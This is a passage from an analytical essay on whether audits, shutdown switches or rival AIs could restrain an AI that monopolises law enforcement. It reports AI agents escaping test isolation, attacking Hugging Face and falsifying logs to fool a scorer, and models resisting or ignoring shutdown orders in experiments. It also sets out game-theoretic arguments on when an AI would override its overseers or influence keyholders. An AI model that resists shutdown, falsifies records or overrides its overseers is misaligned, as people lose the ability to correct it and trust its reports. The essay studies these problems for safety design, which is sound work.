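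Auditors also need a standard. The limit for airborne particles in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two engineers with the same equipment could check each other's readings, but no instrument measures whether a trial was fair. Somebody also has to choose the rules. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check developers' conduct against their stated policies, regulations and the industry's best practice, but an AI that faithfully enforced a cruel law could do well on all three. Clients who can leave don't have to agree on a standard, because each can leave for her own reasons.

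Even with full access and a clear standard, auditors might not understand what they found. In July 2026, OpenAI ran many AI agents on a test of hacking skills. It meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, so they left much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

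The hacking agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own records. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These were attempts to fool the test's automatic scorer, not METR's researchers. An enforcing AI with something to hide would have a stronger reason to tamper with its logs if it expected auditors to read them, and it would probably be better at it.

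Auditors could rely less on an AI's records if they could read its internal workings, which is the aim of interpretability research. An AI model processes words as long lists of numbers called activations. Earlier tools for studying activations produced output that was hard to interpret, so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a way to turn activations into text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the translation is proving workable and that the company's production monitors are starting to use it. But Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They might give an auditor good leads, but failing to find hidden aims with them can't yet establish that an AI has none.

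Brundage and colleagues rank audits by four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they want the leading developers to reach the second soon. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the organisation they inspect only at the highest level, and they say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI and would benefit from more demand for audits, but admitting these limits runs against that interest. They also mainly consider deception by companies. If the AI itself were the deceiver, and more capable than its auditors, the highest level would be even harder to reach.

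### Auditors who need an invitation

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates that the researchers could examine, excluded some related incidents and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it knew that a harsh investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

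Refusing the fee therefore solved only part of the problem that Duflo and colleagues found. An auditor who needs a company's permission to work still has a reason to please it, much as auditors in Gujarat had a reason to please the firms that might rehire them. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and a body that audits the auditors. These measures would help most if companies couldn't refuse an audit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, depended on the companies' agreement to take part.

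US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it had dictated the terms of the audit, citing a New York Times report that the company had allowed data from only one week. He added that other researchers later found nearly 20,000 messages on an abandoned German website from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's, and he called for mandatory independent audits. METR's account is more favourable to the company. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, but invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. METR also found that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Both accounts can be accurate, because a company can cooperate generously within limits it sets itself.

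Auditors also depend on people inside the organisation to tell them where to look. In October 2026, a dispute broke out over OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety team. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

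OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the attack. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of reading an executive's email, though it had given her access and she had asked it to withdraw that access. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they said they feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving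 outside auditors less access.

OpenAI has not published the evidence that would show whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, they could harm audits, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safer to say little to an auditor. If an AI monopolist's staff were all copies of itself, an auditor could hardly expect one copy to inform on another.

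The people under an enforcer need to know what its auditors found. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a security flaw could help criminals, but it leaves the public dependent on whoever reads the full report. US Representative Casar (2026) asked OpenAI for its logs of the incidents and complained that its reply did not include them. Under an AI monopoly, no regulator would stand above the enforcer to receive the parts withheld from the public.

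### A company can lose its market

A state can still punish an AI developer in 2026, so the developer is in roughly the same position as a plant in Gujarat. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

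Restricting a model's access to the market resembles exit by every European customer at once, except that no customer has to notice the problem. The Commission can also both inspect and punish, whereas METR can only report. How far the Commission's powers extend is uncertain. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission might be unable to punish failures that happen before a product goes on sale.

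How well audits deter corruption depends on the penalty. Suppose an enforcer gains 50 from a corrupt verdict, and auditors check 20% of its cases and recognise corruption whenever they see it. A penalty of 250 cancels the gain, because the expected penalty is 20% of 250, or 50. If the auditors recognise corruption only half the time, the penalty has to be 500. If nobody can collect a penalty, the enforcer keeps its 50 even if auditors check every case and make no mistakes.

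By definition, nobody can make an AI monopolist pay or shut it down against its will. It could also close its records or punish the auditors. The researchers OpenAI dismissed could publish a letter and talk to journalists, and OpenAI had no police force to stop them. Critics of an AI monopolist could do the same only if it tolerated them.

Audits that the AI could ignore might still do some good, but only if it already wanted to treat people well. A just AI could misunderstand a local custom or rely on a faulty witness-recognition system, and it would want to know about the mistake. In Gujarat, the auditors' reports also included advice on controlling pollution, which plant managers could use without being threatened. Even then, on Taylor and Pettit's view, people would remain dominated as long as the AI could ignore the auditors whenever it chose.

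### Auditing before handing over power

A supporter of audits can reply that this is a reason to audit early. While people can still decide whether an AI should run the police, they don't need to punish it, because they can refuse to give it the job. This is a good reply, because refusal is a serious penalty for a developer that wants the contract and requires no force against the AI.

The earlier comparison of life with and without rival agencies suggests how much such an audit could achieve. In that comparison, a client's expected loss was 5 + 13*q* with rivals and 88*q* without them, where *q* is the probability that an enforcer turns abusive. If 10% of the AIs that developers offer would turn abusive, and an audit wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones, the audit's value depends on how many of the abusive ones it catches.

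| Audit before the handover | Chance that an approved AI turns abusive | Expected loss with rivals | Expected loss without rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 10% | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Catches 20% of abusive AIs | 9.0% | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Catches 80% of abusive AIs | 2.4% | 5.3 | 2.1 |

On these numbers, a good audit could in principle more than make up for the loss of rivals, while a poor one would leave the client worse off. But an abusive AI that understood what was at stake would have a strong reason to behave well until it had the job, and auditors' ability to detect this depends on interpretability tools that Lindsey doesn't yet consider reliable enough. Nobody could measure the 80% in advance either, because no AI has ever held such power and auditors would have no past cases to learn from.

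An early audit also covers only the AI that the auditors examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model or the software around it can make an audit misleading within days or weeks, and they want an audit's conclusions to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. An AI given permanent power would keep it after those conclusions lapsed. If an approved AI had a 1% chance each year of changing for the worse, it would have about a 39% chance of doing so within 50 years.

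A government could reduce the risk by handing over power in stages. It might let the AI decide parking disputes, audit the results for two years, and then add small thefts. As long as people can take the work back, they can penalize the AI for a bad audit, and the auditors learn from real cases. That stops being true once the AI is strong enough to keep its powers against everyone's wishes. The auditors would have to approve the step that gives it this much power using evidence from when people could still take its powers away.

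## Could a right to shut the AI down replace the power to leave?

Giving an AI lasting power would be less risky if people could still shut it down. Auditors' findings would also be more useful, because somebody could act on them. But a client can leave a protective agency on her own, for any reason, while her neighbours keep their protection, and she can later return and leave again. Shutting down the only enforcer takes a collective decision and ends everyone's protection at once. If the attempt fails, people may never get another chance.

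It also matters whether the switch needs the AI's cooperation. If the switch works even against the AI's will, then whoever holds it can defeat the AI, so the AI isn't a monopolist as defined earlier. People then have to worry about the holder instead. If the switch works only because the AI chooses to obey, they have to worry about what would make the AI disobey.

### Who may press it

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, treats stopping a machine as a problem of legal design, in which somebody has to settle who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. Giving everybody the power to stop a machine doesn't ensure that anybody will use it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. An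 AI that policed a country couldn't have a stop button that anybody could press anyway, because criminals would use it.

Perez had two AI models from rival companies classify about 1,400 recorded cases of harm involving AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 cases that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Perez judged that a stop had been possible but absent in 632 cases, mainly for lack of legal authority in 506 and lack of technical means in the other 126. A coding rule that put deepfakes in the legal group accounts for many of the 506. Among highly autonomous systems, the pattern reversed, with technical means missing in 30 cases and legal authority in five.

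Existing law gives people very little say over whether an AI that makes decisions about them keeps running. Under the EU's AI Act, a person can ask for an explanation of certain decisions and complain to a regulator, but she can't halt the system. Perez thinks this is right for a loan or an exam grade. In her view, someone should review the decision, and halting the system makes sense only if it errs systematically. Under a single enforcer, a wrongly convicted woman would then have to persuade whoever controlled the off switch that her case was part of a pattern.

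An order to stop can also affect far more people than intended. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It disputed the government's reasons throughout, and finished restoring access on 1 July. Users could switch to other companies' models in the meantime, but people who lost their only police force for three weeks would have no replacement.

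### A minority that needs the switch

Suppose an AI protects 100 people. As in the earlier examples, proper protection is worth 100 to each of them and going without is worth 20. The AI treats 90 of them well and abuses the other ten so badly that each loses 500. If the majority decides whether to shut the AI down, the 90 would each have to give up 80 to rescue the ten, and they may well decline.

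A benevolent official who added up everyone's gains and losses would also decline to shut the AI down. The 90 would lose a total of 7,200. Each victim would go from −400 to 20, so the ten would gain a total of 4,200. If a rival agency had been willing to take the ten, they could have left without any loss to the 90.

The rules could let any ten people press the switch. That would protect this minority, but it would also let ten people with no grievance demand money for not pressing it. The other 90 would have reason to pay up to 7,200.

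If one person or a small committee holds the switch, an AI that wants to keep running has a reason to please them and nobody else. A president with the switch could threaten to shut the AI down unless it acquitted his brother, even if he had no formal power to give it orders. A just AI might refuse and let him shut it down, but then the whole country would lose its protection. Either way, people would still depend on someone they can't leave, and on Taylor and Pettit's view they would be at his mercy even if he never made such a threat.

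### When the threat is believable

People will press the switch only if they expect continued abuse to be worse than losing the AI's protection. With the same figures, each person will tolerate mistreatment of up to 100 − 20 = 80, whereas a client with a good alternative agency tolerated only 13. An AI that knows this can ignore threats to shut it down over mistreatment below 80.

The figure of 80 can change over time. In the AI's first year, a country might still have most of its detectives, judges and prison officers, and going back to them might be worth 70. People would then tolerate 30. Twenty years later those workers have retired, nobody has trained successors, and the alternative is worth 20, so people would tolerate 80. This can happen without any plotting by the AI, if it is better at the work and people keep handing more of it over.

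People can more easily threaten to shut the AI down if they can replace it afterwards. Suppose they look five years ahead, each lose 80 for every month without protection, and get a well-behaved replacement after six months. They would each lose 480 by shutting the AI down. Abuse that takes 8 a month from each person also adds up to 480 over five years, so they will shut the AI down if they expect worse abuse than that.

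| Time to replace the AI | Monthly mistreatment people will tolerate |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 8 |
| 30 months | 40 |
| 5 years or more | 80 |

If a replacement would take a month, the threat of shutdown restrains the AI better than exit did in the earlier example, because people who shut the AI down end the abuse permanently. This holds only if everyone suffers equally from the abuse and the replacement is better.

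The figure also depends on whether the switch works. If there is an even chance that the AI survives the attempt and punishes people by taking another 20 a month from each, the figure for a six-month gap rises from 8 to 28.

### Why an AI might leave its off switch alone

An AI could resist shutdown even without a survival instinct, because it usually can't achieve its goal, whatever that is, once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, looks for a reason an AI could have not to disable its off switch.

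"The Off-Switch Game" describes an AI that is considering some action. The AI can go ahead without asking, switch itself off, or tell a human its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the AI off. It wants whatever is best for her but isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the action is a police raid. The AI estimates a 70% chance that the raid is worth +10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Shutting the AI down is worth 0 to her.

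- If it goes ahead without asking, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- If it waits for someone who always judges correctly, she stops the bad raids and it expects 0.7 × 10 = 7.
- If she errs 10% of the time, she allows nine in ten good raids and one in ten bad ones. It then expects 0.63 × 10 − 0.03 × 20 = 5.7.

The AI waits because the human's decision gives it new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a human who always judges correctly is never worse for the AI than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The advantage shrinks as the AI becomes more confident about the outcome.

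| AI's confidence that the raid is good | Going ahead | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting for a judge who errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which the AI won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 | 2% |

At 99% confidence, the AI does better by ignoring a judge who is right nine times out of ten. With these payoffs, it stops deferring to her once it is about 95% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't. An AI far more capable than any human might see all of its overseers this way, and on some matters it might be right to.

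Keeping the AI unsure of what people want doesn't solve this. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), an AI that is too certain of what people want has less reason to defer to someone irrational, and one that is too uncertain is of little use to them. A police force that asked permission before every arrest would have the second problem. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is fallible, the AI will leave the switch alone only if it has some uncertainty, which is a reason not to build AI with learning methods that ignore uncertainty. But uncertainty alone isn't enough. In the 90% row of the table, an AI with a 10% doubt still overrides a judge who errs 20% of the time.

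An AI may have reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which an AI helps someone delete files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows which version its code will work on. If the AI asks her about every piece of code, she can't tell which kind it has. If it asks only about one kind, she knows which kind she is being asked about, and her answers improve. The AI can therefore do best for her by deciding about the other kind itself. An AI enforcer with millions of case files would know a great deal that its overseers didn't, so even if it wanted to help them, it could have many similar reasons not to ask.

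The game also assumes that the AI treats the human's decision as worth learning from. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. An enforcer would have good reason to doubt that it would, because the game has one human whose wishes define success, while an enforcer serves millions of people who disagree. If a keyholder presses the switch just after the AI has opened an investigation into them, the AI learns what the keyholder wants but very little about what is good for anyone else.

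### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) doesn't assume that the AI wants what people want. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that suggest useful agents will often interfere with the button.

The first is about an AI that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. If it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing. If it would rather shut down, it will try to get someone to press. The proof makes six assumptions about the AI:

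- How it ranks two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its rankings fit together, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a better chance of an outcome it likes more.
- Moving probability between prospects it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

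This first theorem also assumes that the AI loses nothing by tampering, and its conclusion is close to common sense: an AI that prefers one outcome will make it likelier if it loses nothing by doing so. The second theorem shows why a useful AI would have a preference. Imagine an AI that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the length is the same. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short life and three in a long one, it must then prefer four facts in a long life to three in a short one. Provided it can compare every pair, it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. In the other 30 or more, it would prefer either that somebody pressed the button or that nobody did.

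Tampering usually takes time and effort, so the third theorem is about patience. Suppose an AI prefers achieving 9 today and 12 tomorrow to achieving 10 on both days, and prefers 10 on both days to 10 today followed by shutdown. It must then prefer the first option to the last, which means it would give up 1 today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. More patient AIs will give up more. This matters for enforcement because a protective agency needs to be able to wait two years to catch a gang, and an AI patient enough to do that may also be patient enough to spend two years trying to influence the keyholders.

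A penalty for tampering with the shutdown mechanism won't deter an AI that gains more by staying on. If the penalty is 1,000 and the AI can gain 2,000 by staying on, it will tamper and accept the penalty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) works out formal conditions under which an AI would never block its own shutdown or cause it. Perez summarises the result as meaning that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task, so the AI has to put obeying the stop command before every other goal.

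### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, does not dispute the proofs but denies that they show how hard it would be to stop an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. In Thornley's first theorem, nobody has asked the AI to shut down. Thorstad compares the AI to a dog that finds something disgusting on a walk and would prefer to eat it, but drops it when told to.

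A request to shut down could change an AI's behaviour in two ways. First, people who urgently ask an AI to stop probably know of some danger, so an AI that believes them may now want to shut down. Second, carrying on would now mean defying them, and an AI that cares about people's wishes might be unwilling to do that, even if it would happily have kept running had nobody asked it to stop. Thorstad argues that the theorem leads to a catastrophe only if one also assumes that the AI will be badly confused about what people want, or will hardly care, even when they insist.

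Thornley considers training an AI to dislike tampering with its shutdown button, but doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was strong and general enough. Thorstad answers that this special training is necessary only if the AI is already willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. An AI that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one that wouldn't stop for anything.

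This is a good reply about extinction, which is Thorstad's concern, but it is weaker on injustice. An AI that cares about people would be struck to learn that they thought it was about to kill them all. But an enforcer hears complaints every day, many from people it has rightly convicted. If it mistreats a minority while the majority is content, it may see a demand that it shut down as another complaint from the guilty. Even if it cares a great deal about what people want, it could conclude that most of them want it to continue.

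Thorstad also warns that fixes for shutdown resistance can make agents perform worse. Thornley favours building agents that compare outcomes only when they last equally long, so that they have no reason to delay or hasten their own shutdown. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way to collect coins on a grid. Thorstad objects that such an agent will sometimes decline to extend the game, even when doing so would let it collect far more coins. An enforcer with the same indifference might do too little to protect its power supply, even from criminals who want to shut it down.

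### Tests on real models

Thorstad reviews the best-known experiment on AI shutdown, by Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Clear instructions to allow it reduced this to almost zero in two of them, and the third needed much stronger wording before it complied. Those models are now old, and the experiment gave them no reason to put stopping ahead of the maths and no way to check who was asking.

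Newer tests deal with part of this. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted an order to stop into recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks and tested how seven recent models responded. The models could check whether the order carried the operator's digital signature. The 63,000 trials used six different orders, inserted at up to ten points in each recording. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' work.

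The table shows the results on the set where the models resisted most. It also covers two trials without signatures. In one, the order was genuine, and in the other, the researchers hid a false order in a file the model was reading.

| Model | Ignored a genuine order it could check | Ignored a genuine order it couldn't check | Obeyed a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
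| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Most models obeyed more often when they could check that an order was genuine. Without signatures, the models that obeyed genuine orders most reliably also tended to obey false ones, while those that rejected false orders ignored genuine ones too. Perez also describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An enforcing AI would need a very reliable way to recognise the keyholders, and whoever issued the signatures would also be a keyholder.

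Some models checked the signature, found that it was genuine and carried on anyway. In the developers' recordings, about 61% of the failures came after a successful check. When models gave a reason, they often said that the task came first or was nearly finished. An enforcer always has an unfinished case, so an AI that postponed its own shutdown to finish its work might never stop.

Even a low rate of ignoring shutdown orders can matter when there are many copies. If 10,000 copies of an enforcing AI were ordered to shut down and 0.3% ignored the order, 30 would keep running. At 11.7%, 1,170 would. The copies might instead all comply or all refuse.

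Biyani and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap, which is that they tested whether a model obeys an order to stop, not whether it would prevent anyone from giving the order. An AI that talked its operators out of pressing the switch would get a perfect score. An AI monopolist would have many ways to prevent the order, since it could arrest the keyholders and would supply much of the evidence they relied on. The models were also pursuing goals that the task had given them, so the results are weak evidence of how an AI with aims of its own would behave.

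### Switches that people could afford to use

Perez concludes that a stop shouldn't depend on the AI's obedience. A model only produces output, and ordinary software turns that output into action, so people can close its accounts, cut its network connection, turn off the servers or withhold electricity without its cooperation. None of these is enough alone, because a program may restart elsewhere and orders already sent may still take effect. They also work only while people control the servers and power stations. The designs below therefore have to be in place before an AI can seize that control, and have to prevent it from doing so.

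Suppose five people hold keys to the AI's shutdown switch. When there is good reason to shut it down, each has a 20% chance of failing to act because the AI has bribed, frightened or misled them. When there is no good reason, each has a 5% chance of wanting to shut it down anyway.

| Keys needed | Chance of a justified shutdown | Chance of an unjustified one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.97% | 23% |
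| Three of the five | 94% | 0.1% |
| All five | 33% | Almost none |

Requiring three of the five keys works well here because the holders fail independently. But an AI could mislead all five with the same false report, and one that runs the police needs to detain only three. Dividing the keys prevents one person from becoming the new monopolist, though the committee could still act as a monopolist. Dividing them doesn't help an abused minority unless the abuse troubles at least three holders.

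People could suspend one of the AI's powers and leave the rest alone. If its power to detain people before trial is worth 5 to each client, and people can suspend that power separately, they will tolerate abuse of 5 from it instead of 80. The threat becomes believable again because people would lose little by carrying it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 but not passed by Congress, takes this approach to AI companies. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down its system. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

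A suspension could also cover one person's case. Perez proposes a delay before certain actions become irreversible, such as a bank transfer that waits before it settles. An enforcer might likewise have to wait 30 days before selling a seized house, giving the owner time to get a human court to review the case. This is the closest that a stop comes to exit, because a mistreated person can start it alone without taking protection away from her neighbours. Guilty people would use it too, so it suits property disputes better than cases where someone is armed and dangerous. The delay is also only temporary, and if the human court sides with her, the ruling helps her only if the AI obeys it.

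**Authority that lapses.** Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their permission to run. The AI would then shut down by default, which helps in cases like the escalator, where everyone could act and nobody did. An AI that depended on such chips also wouldn't need to agree to stop. But refusing to renew is still a shutdown, so people who would tolerate 80 before pressing a button would tolerate as much before letting the permission lapse. Legislatures sometimes miss deadlines, and a budget dispute could leave a country without police. Perez notes that the system's effect depends on who decides about renewal and what evidence they have. An AI that could make its own chips, or copy the renewal key, could keep running without permission.

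Perez also wants orders to stop an AI to expire after a short time unless the authorities show again that the orders are necessary. This is the opposite default, since the AI comes back if nobody acts. It makes sense for a company whose AI an official may have stopped for bad reasons. But people might never manage to stop an enforcer a second time, so they would want its authority to expire and any suspension to last until someone had shown that it was safe to end it.

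Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service while an AI is off, enough to triage patients or keep the water running. The equivalent for enforcement is a reserve of police officers, judges and jailers who can deal with violent crime for a few months. If the reserve raises the value of life without the AI from 20 to 60, people will tolerate losing 40 instead of 80 before they shut the AI down for good. If they can replace the AI within six months, the loss they will tolerate falls from 8 a month to 4. A reserve makes the threat of a shutdown more believable than any other design does, because people lose less by carrying it out.

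Reserve officers who never work soon lose their skills. People could switch the AI off for a week every year and have the reserve take over, which would keep the officers in practice and test whether the AI still obeyed. But an AI that planned to resist only when it mattered would pass every drill. Voters might also tire of paying for officers who are slower and make more mistakes than the AI, much as Nozick's clients have little reason to choose a second-best agency.

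The reserve's commander should not hold a shutdown key, because someone who could both switch off the AI and command the only armed force left would be better placed to seize power than most generals have ever been.

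## Could several AIs check one another, or would they collude?

A human reserve could keep order for a few months after a shutdown, but it would be much weaker than the AI it replaced, while a second AI might not be. If several AIs of similar ability already enforced the law in one territory, a client unhappy with hers could switch to another, which could defend her against the first. Of the possible replacements for client exit, this is the closest to Nozick's starting point, and it could in principle do all four of exit's tasks: the AIs could check thousands of one another's cases, clients could take their fees elsewhere and escape the AI they left, and rivals could fight an AI that turned on people.

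Such an arrangement would prevent an AI monopoly, but it couldn't restrain one that already existed. As long as the others can resist the strongest AI, it isn't a monopolist as defined earlier. But if the AIs all joined forces against their clients, people would be as helpless as under a single AI. The arrangement therefore needs several things at once:

- The AIs are of comparable strength, so that none can defeat the rest.
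- They have independent origins, so that a fault in one isn't also a fault in the others.
- Clients can switch from one AI to another.
- Defence works well enough for an AI to survive an attack.
- The AIs can't profit from an agreement against their clients.

Clients may find it hard to switch agencies even when there are several. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) describes a model by the economist Daniel Sutter in which agencies are stronger than their customers and may use that strength to stop them from leaving. An AI that controlled a client's bank account and front door could do this easily, so the other AIs would have to be willing to help her leave.

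How well defence has to work depends on how much a small advantage in strength is worth. Powell and Stringham report the economist Jack Hirshleifer's argument that armed groups can coexist without a state only if the returns to fighting diminish strongly. In a common formula for these contests, each side's share of the prize is its strength raised to a power *m*, divided by the sum of both sides' strengths raised to that power. Suppose two AIs have strengths of 60 and 40. If *m* is 0.5, the stronger one gets about 55% of the prize, which would hardly justify a war. If *m* is 5, it gets about 88%. If an AI could disable a rival's data centres within minutes, before the rival could respond, *m* would be high.

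Hirshleifer's condition may be too strict, since anarchy can last without it in a later model that Powell and Stringham describe. Kjell Hausken assumes that members of a group leave the fighting to one another, and finds that this shirking keeps violence down. AIs might lack this restraint, because copies of an AI that shared a single goal would have no reason to shirk.

### The dispute over cartels

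In Nozick's account, evenly matched agencies avoid war by setting up a common court, and evenly matched AIs might do the same. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that such cooperation leads back to a state. As Caplan (1993) summarizes the argument in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, before attacking it, protection is a "network industry", in which firms have to cooperate with their competitors to be in business at all. Unlike a supermarket, a protective agency has little to sell if its competitors ignore it, because its customers need other agencies to respect its verdicts.

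A network of agencies that settles disputes could also collude to raise prices. Most cartels fail because members secretly undercut one another or new firms enter. The network could expel members who undercut it and refuse to settle disputes with new firms. Clients would avoid both, because neither could promise to settle disputes peacefully. Cowen concluded that if agencies can punish outlaws together, they can also punish competitors, and if they can't, nobody restrains the outlaws.

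In his reply, *Law as a Private Good* (1994), David Friedman accepted that agencies would need agreements with one another but denied that they would need a single industry-wide one, according to Powell and Stringham. Twenty agencies could sign 190 contracts, one for each pair. Friedman compared these to a grocery store's contracts with its suppliers, which don't help grocers fix prices. He also expected outlaw agencies to lose customers without anybody organising against them.

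Cowen's *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* (1994) disputes this last point. An agency that promised never to hand over a guilty client might do very well in the market, so other agencies would have to act together to stop it. Cowen also thinks that counting agencies is misleading, because today's many police forces and local governments still act together. He would instead count the bodies that can make a final ruling.

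Caplan and Stringham (2003) gave the best answer to Cowen's dilemma. *Networks, law, and the paradox of cooperation* distinguishes cooperation that enforces itself from cooperation that doesn't. Suppose any agency that deals with an outlaw loses 10 through unpaid debts and injured staff. Each agency will avoid the outlaw whatever the others do. But suppose five agencies agree to overcharge. Each earns an extra 20 if all keep to the agreement, but one that secretly undercuts the rest earns an extra 35. Each has a reason to cheat, so the agreement collapses unless somebody punishes cheats. Agencies may therefore be able to shun outlaws without being able to run a cartel.

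American banks in the nineteenth century provide some evidence. They formed clearinghouses, which settled payments between member banks, inspected their books and could expel unsound members. Powell and Stringham say that the clearinghouses tried to fix interest rates and failed. Caplan and Stringham add that banks could leave. Members of a system run by the Suffolk Bank of Boston resented its rules and its high-handed manner, and many of them switched to a rival when one opened in 1858. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the Suffolk Bank had no armed force to stop them from leaving.

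Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, concede that a cartel takes more organisation than a system for settling disputes. But they think such a system already takes a lot of organisation, because its members have to decide who belongs, who arbitrates, which rules apply and what happens to an agency that ignores a ruling. Agencies that can do all that can also vote not to arbitrate with a newcomer.

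Cowen and Sutter argue that a member has less reason to make a separate deal with the newcomer than to undercut a cartel's prices. A firm that cuts its prices gains customers, but an agency that gives way to a newcomer in a dispute disappoints its own client, may lose others to tougher agencies, and risks expulsion from the network. Refusing to give way may therefore be in the agency's own interest.

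They give the example of the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which American colleges formed in the early 1900s to limit violence in football. Somebody had to write the rules and identify colleges that broke them. The same organisation later limited what colleges could give their players, and from 1952 it punished colleges that paid players.

Caplan and Stringham have the better argument about prices, and Cowen and Sutter have the better argument about whether new agencies can enter the market. Entry matters more to a client because, by the earlier calculations, she will tolerate far more mistreatment when no new agency can survive.

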